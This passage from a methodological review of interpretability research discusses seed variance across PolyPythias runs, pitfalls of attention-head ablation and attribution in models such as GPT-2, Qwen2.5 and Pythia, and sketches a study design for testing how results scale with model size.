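van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, provided those extra runs for the smaller Pythia models. They trained nine new models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with different starting weights and different arrangements of the same text. Together with the original models, this makes ten per size. Performance was mostly consistent between runs, but two of the ten 410M models were outliers on multiple-choice tasks, and both had sudden spikes in their loss during training. A researcher with only one model per size could get one of these by chance.

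The runs also differed in ways that average accuracy does not show. On two multiple-choice tests, models of the same size gave matching answers only moderately often, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Which prompts a model answers correctly therefore depends partly on its random seed. Repeating this comparison at the larger sizes would be expensive. Biderman and colleagues considered training several copies of each model in the original suite but estimated that 25 seeds would cost about $10 million.

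### What interventions add

Even if researchers ruled out all of these explanations, the correlation would not show that the model uses the tokens or heads in question. Interventions can test whether it does, but they can also fail.

An ablation can remove the wrong thing. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested two ways to ablate heads in GPT-2 small. Each of the model's 12 heads per layer produces 64 numbers. The model joins these into a list of 768, which the output projection mixes to produce an update for the residual stream. Setting one head's 64 numbers to zero before the projection removes that head, but setting 64 numbers to zero after the projection removes part of every head's contribution, because the heads are already mixed.

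Huang found the incorrect version in existing code and measured how much difference it made. The model had to complete sequences such as "apple chair river stone. apple chair river" with "stone". Across all 144 heads, the effects of the two methods had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In the smaller DistilGPT2, the correlation was 0.001. Researchers who made this mistake could draw conclusions about individual heads without having removed any of them.

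Measuring performance by accuracy can also hide an effect. Accuracy can't fall below zero, and near 100% it may not change even when the model becomes much less confident. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying problems right and none of the arithmetic problems that Huang used for comparison, so Huang measured the log-probability of the correct answer, which can change in both cases. The same problem can affect comparisons of model size, because a small model may score near 0% on a task where a large one scores near 100%.

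Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on half of the copying problems and tested them on the other half. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by an average of 0.412, compared with 0.029 for randomly chosen heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. None of the 1,000 random sets had as large an effect. This is good evidence that the selected heads matter for copying.

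There was much less evidence that the selected heads matter specifically for copying. Removing them also made correct arithmetic answers less probable, by about 0.27. The difference between the two tasks was larger than for most random sets of heads, but not significantly so (p = 0.078), and the result was weaker in a larger run (p = 0.274). The heads selected in DistilGPT2 did pass this test. Huang acknowledges that some of the damage may also be a side effect of setting heads to zero.

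Random heads are also a fairly weak control when researchers select heads by their attention patterns. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) compared its selected heads with stricter controls, which came from the same layers and had similar attention to key words, similar output size and a similar direct effect on one of the candidate answers. For probe attribution, a useful control would be a head that attends to the same tokens just as strongly but has a low HeadScore. If removing that head does as much damage as removing a high-scoring one, the HeadScore adds nothing to what attention already shows.

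Kadem and Zheng describe redundancy as a general problem for head ablation. It may also be worse in larger models, because they have more heads that could act as backups. Removing one head could therefore have less effect in a larger model, even if the model depends just as much on the information that head carries.

### Attention patterns that predict a rule but work against it

The effect of an ablation can also differ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small one- to three-layer transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Each training string either satisfied two rules or broke both. The first rule required equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the second also required them to nest properly. The team tested the models on strings such as "))((", which satisfy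 only the first rule.

In some models, certain attention heads distinguished positions where too many parentheses had closed from other positions. Models whose heads did this on familiar strings were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the new ones, so the attention pattern helped predict which rule a model had learned.

To test whether the pattern was responsible, the team forced every head to attend equally to all previous tokens. This reduced the use of the nesting rule in models with heads that consistently attended to the misplaced positions. Other heads favoured different positions depending on how the string ended. Their attention pattern predicted the nesting rule but worked against it, since the same intervention made the rule more common in models with these heads.

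On familiar strings, the intervention lowered accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings had a correlation of 0.24. So testing an ablation on ordinary sentences about bridges might reveal little about what the model does with a bridge over a railway beside a river. These were tiny classifiers, and in a second experiment with English questions, ablation didn't change behaviour on new examples. But the results show that stronger agreement in larger models could help predict their behaviour without explaining it.

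*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tests whether an important head's output carries the specific information that researchers attribute to it. Five heads in Qwen2.5 7B mattered for adding and subtracting times. Removing the leading head and then restoring its output while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. But copying its output from an addition problem into a subtraction problem did not make the model add. It raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21, less than the 1.34 from copying the output from another subtraction problem. The head seems to have carried general information about the prompt rather than an instruction to add. Quirke ran the full version of this test on only about half of the model and task combinations.

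### A case where attribution and intervention agree

Attribution can identify heads that matter if researchers check it against interventions. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave Pythia 410M prompts with 200 symbols, each B or C, and varied the number of each. They measured the resulting shift in the model's preference between two answer words, which they call the count effect. They scored each head by how much its output directly favoured one word over the other, tested the most promising heads with interventions, and built sets of at most 12 of the model's 384 heads.

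Removing these sets of heads eliminated 65.5% to 91.6% of the count effect, depending on how the symbols were arranged, while removing random sets from the same layers eliminated 2% to 7%. Across 500 sets for each arrangement, a set's total attribution score had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.92 with the effect of removing it. However, these scores described the model's own answer, while TokenScore and HeadScore describe a probe's decision.

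The heads also affected decisions about ordinary language. Each problem contained 16 reports, such as "the item is open" and "the item is not closed", and the model had to judge whether more of them supported one state than the other. The reports mentioned both states equally often, so the model could not find the answer by counting words. Removing eight heads chosen using only symbol prompts lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers.

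The team acknowledge that the heads might help write "yes" or "no" rather than weigh the reports. Looking only at attention weights would also have missed much of what the heads did. For three of the four arrangements of symbols, the team swapped either the attention pattern of a representative head or the content it wrote between prompts with different counts. Swapping the content reproduced most of the count effect, with scores of 0.85 to 0.92 out of 1, while swapping the attention pattern scored 0.12 to 0.35.

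In a later version of the experiment, removing the heads lowered accuracy by 7.4 points in Pythia 410M and 8.6 points in Pythia 1B. This difference is almost no evidence about the effect of scale, because it comes from two model sizes with a single selection run for each.

### A study that could credit size

The PolyPythias models are a good starting point because they include ten training runs at each of five sizes. Each run should count as one observation, however many prompts the researchers use. If size had no effect, the chance that all ten runs at a larger size would score higher than all ten at a smaller size would be 1 in 184,756. Such a result would be much stronger evidence than four single models scoring in order of size. The researchers should include outlying runs in the main analysis and then repeat it without them.

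The smallest models must be able to do the task. Van der Wal and colleagues found that models of all five sizes performed at chance on the harder multiple-choice tests, so the prompts should state the relation and ask for simple information about it. Some prompts should separate the relation from its usual cues, as the railway sentence does.

Before looking at the results, the researchers would write down how they will choose heads, treat the first token and combine layers. They would choose heads from an equal number of candidates at each model size, using one set of sentences, and measure agreement on another. Because TokenScore includes the attention weight, they would compare each head's attention with the rest of the score, after removing the effect of position. They would also train several probes per model on separate sentences so that they could equalise reliability.

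Researchers would then repeat the comparison at matched loss. If the trend remained, differences in training could still explain it. In the Pythia suite, for example, larger models were trained with lower learning rates, so the researchers would need to retrain at least one size with another size's learning rate. Pythia 410M and 1.4B have the same number of layers and heads, so retraining the 1.4B model with the 410M model's learning rate would help isolate the effect of width.

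The last step would be to remove the selected heads on new prompts. *ObserverBench* (2026) used a similar procedure at a single model size. It ranked 784 heads by attention, ablated the top 32 individually on one set of prompts and selected eight. On 256 other prompts, removing those eight had a much larger effect than removing matched controls. To study the effect of size, researchers would ablate the heads before the output projection, replace each head's output with its average as well as with zero, and measure log-probabilities. They would also remove heads in groups, in case larger models have more backup heads. If larger models rely more on the relevant words, blocking attention to "crosses" should change their answers more than blocking attention to "bridge", and this difference should grow with size.

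Such a study would only cover models up to 410 million parameters unless someone paid for more training runs. Researchers could use the trend to predict results for the Pythia models from 1 to 12 billion parameters before measuring them. Accurate predictions would be good evidence that the trend continues, but wrong ones would be harder to interpret because there is only one standard training run at each of those sizes.
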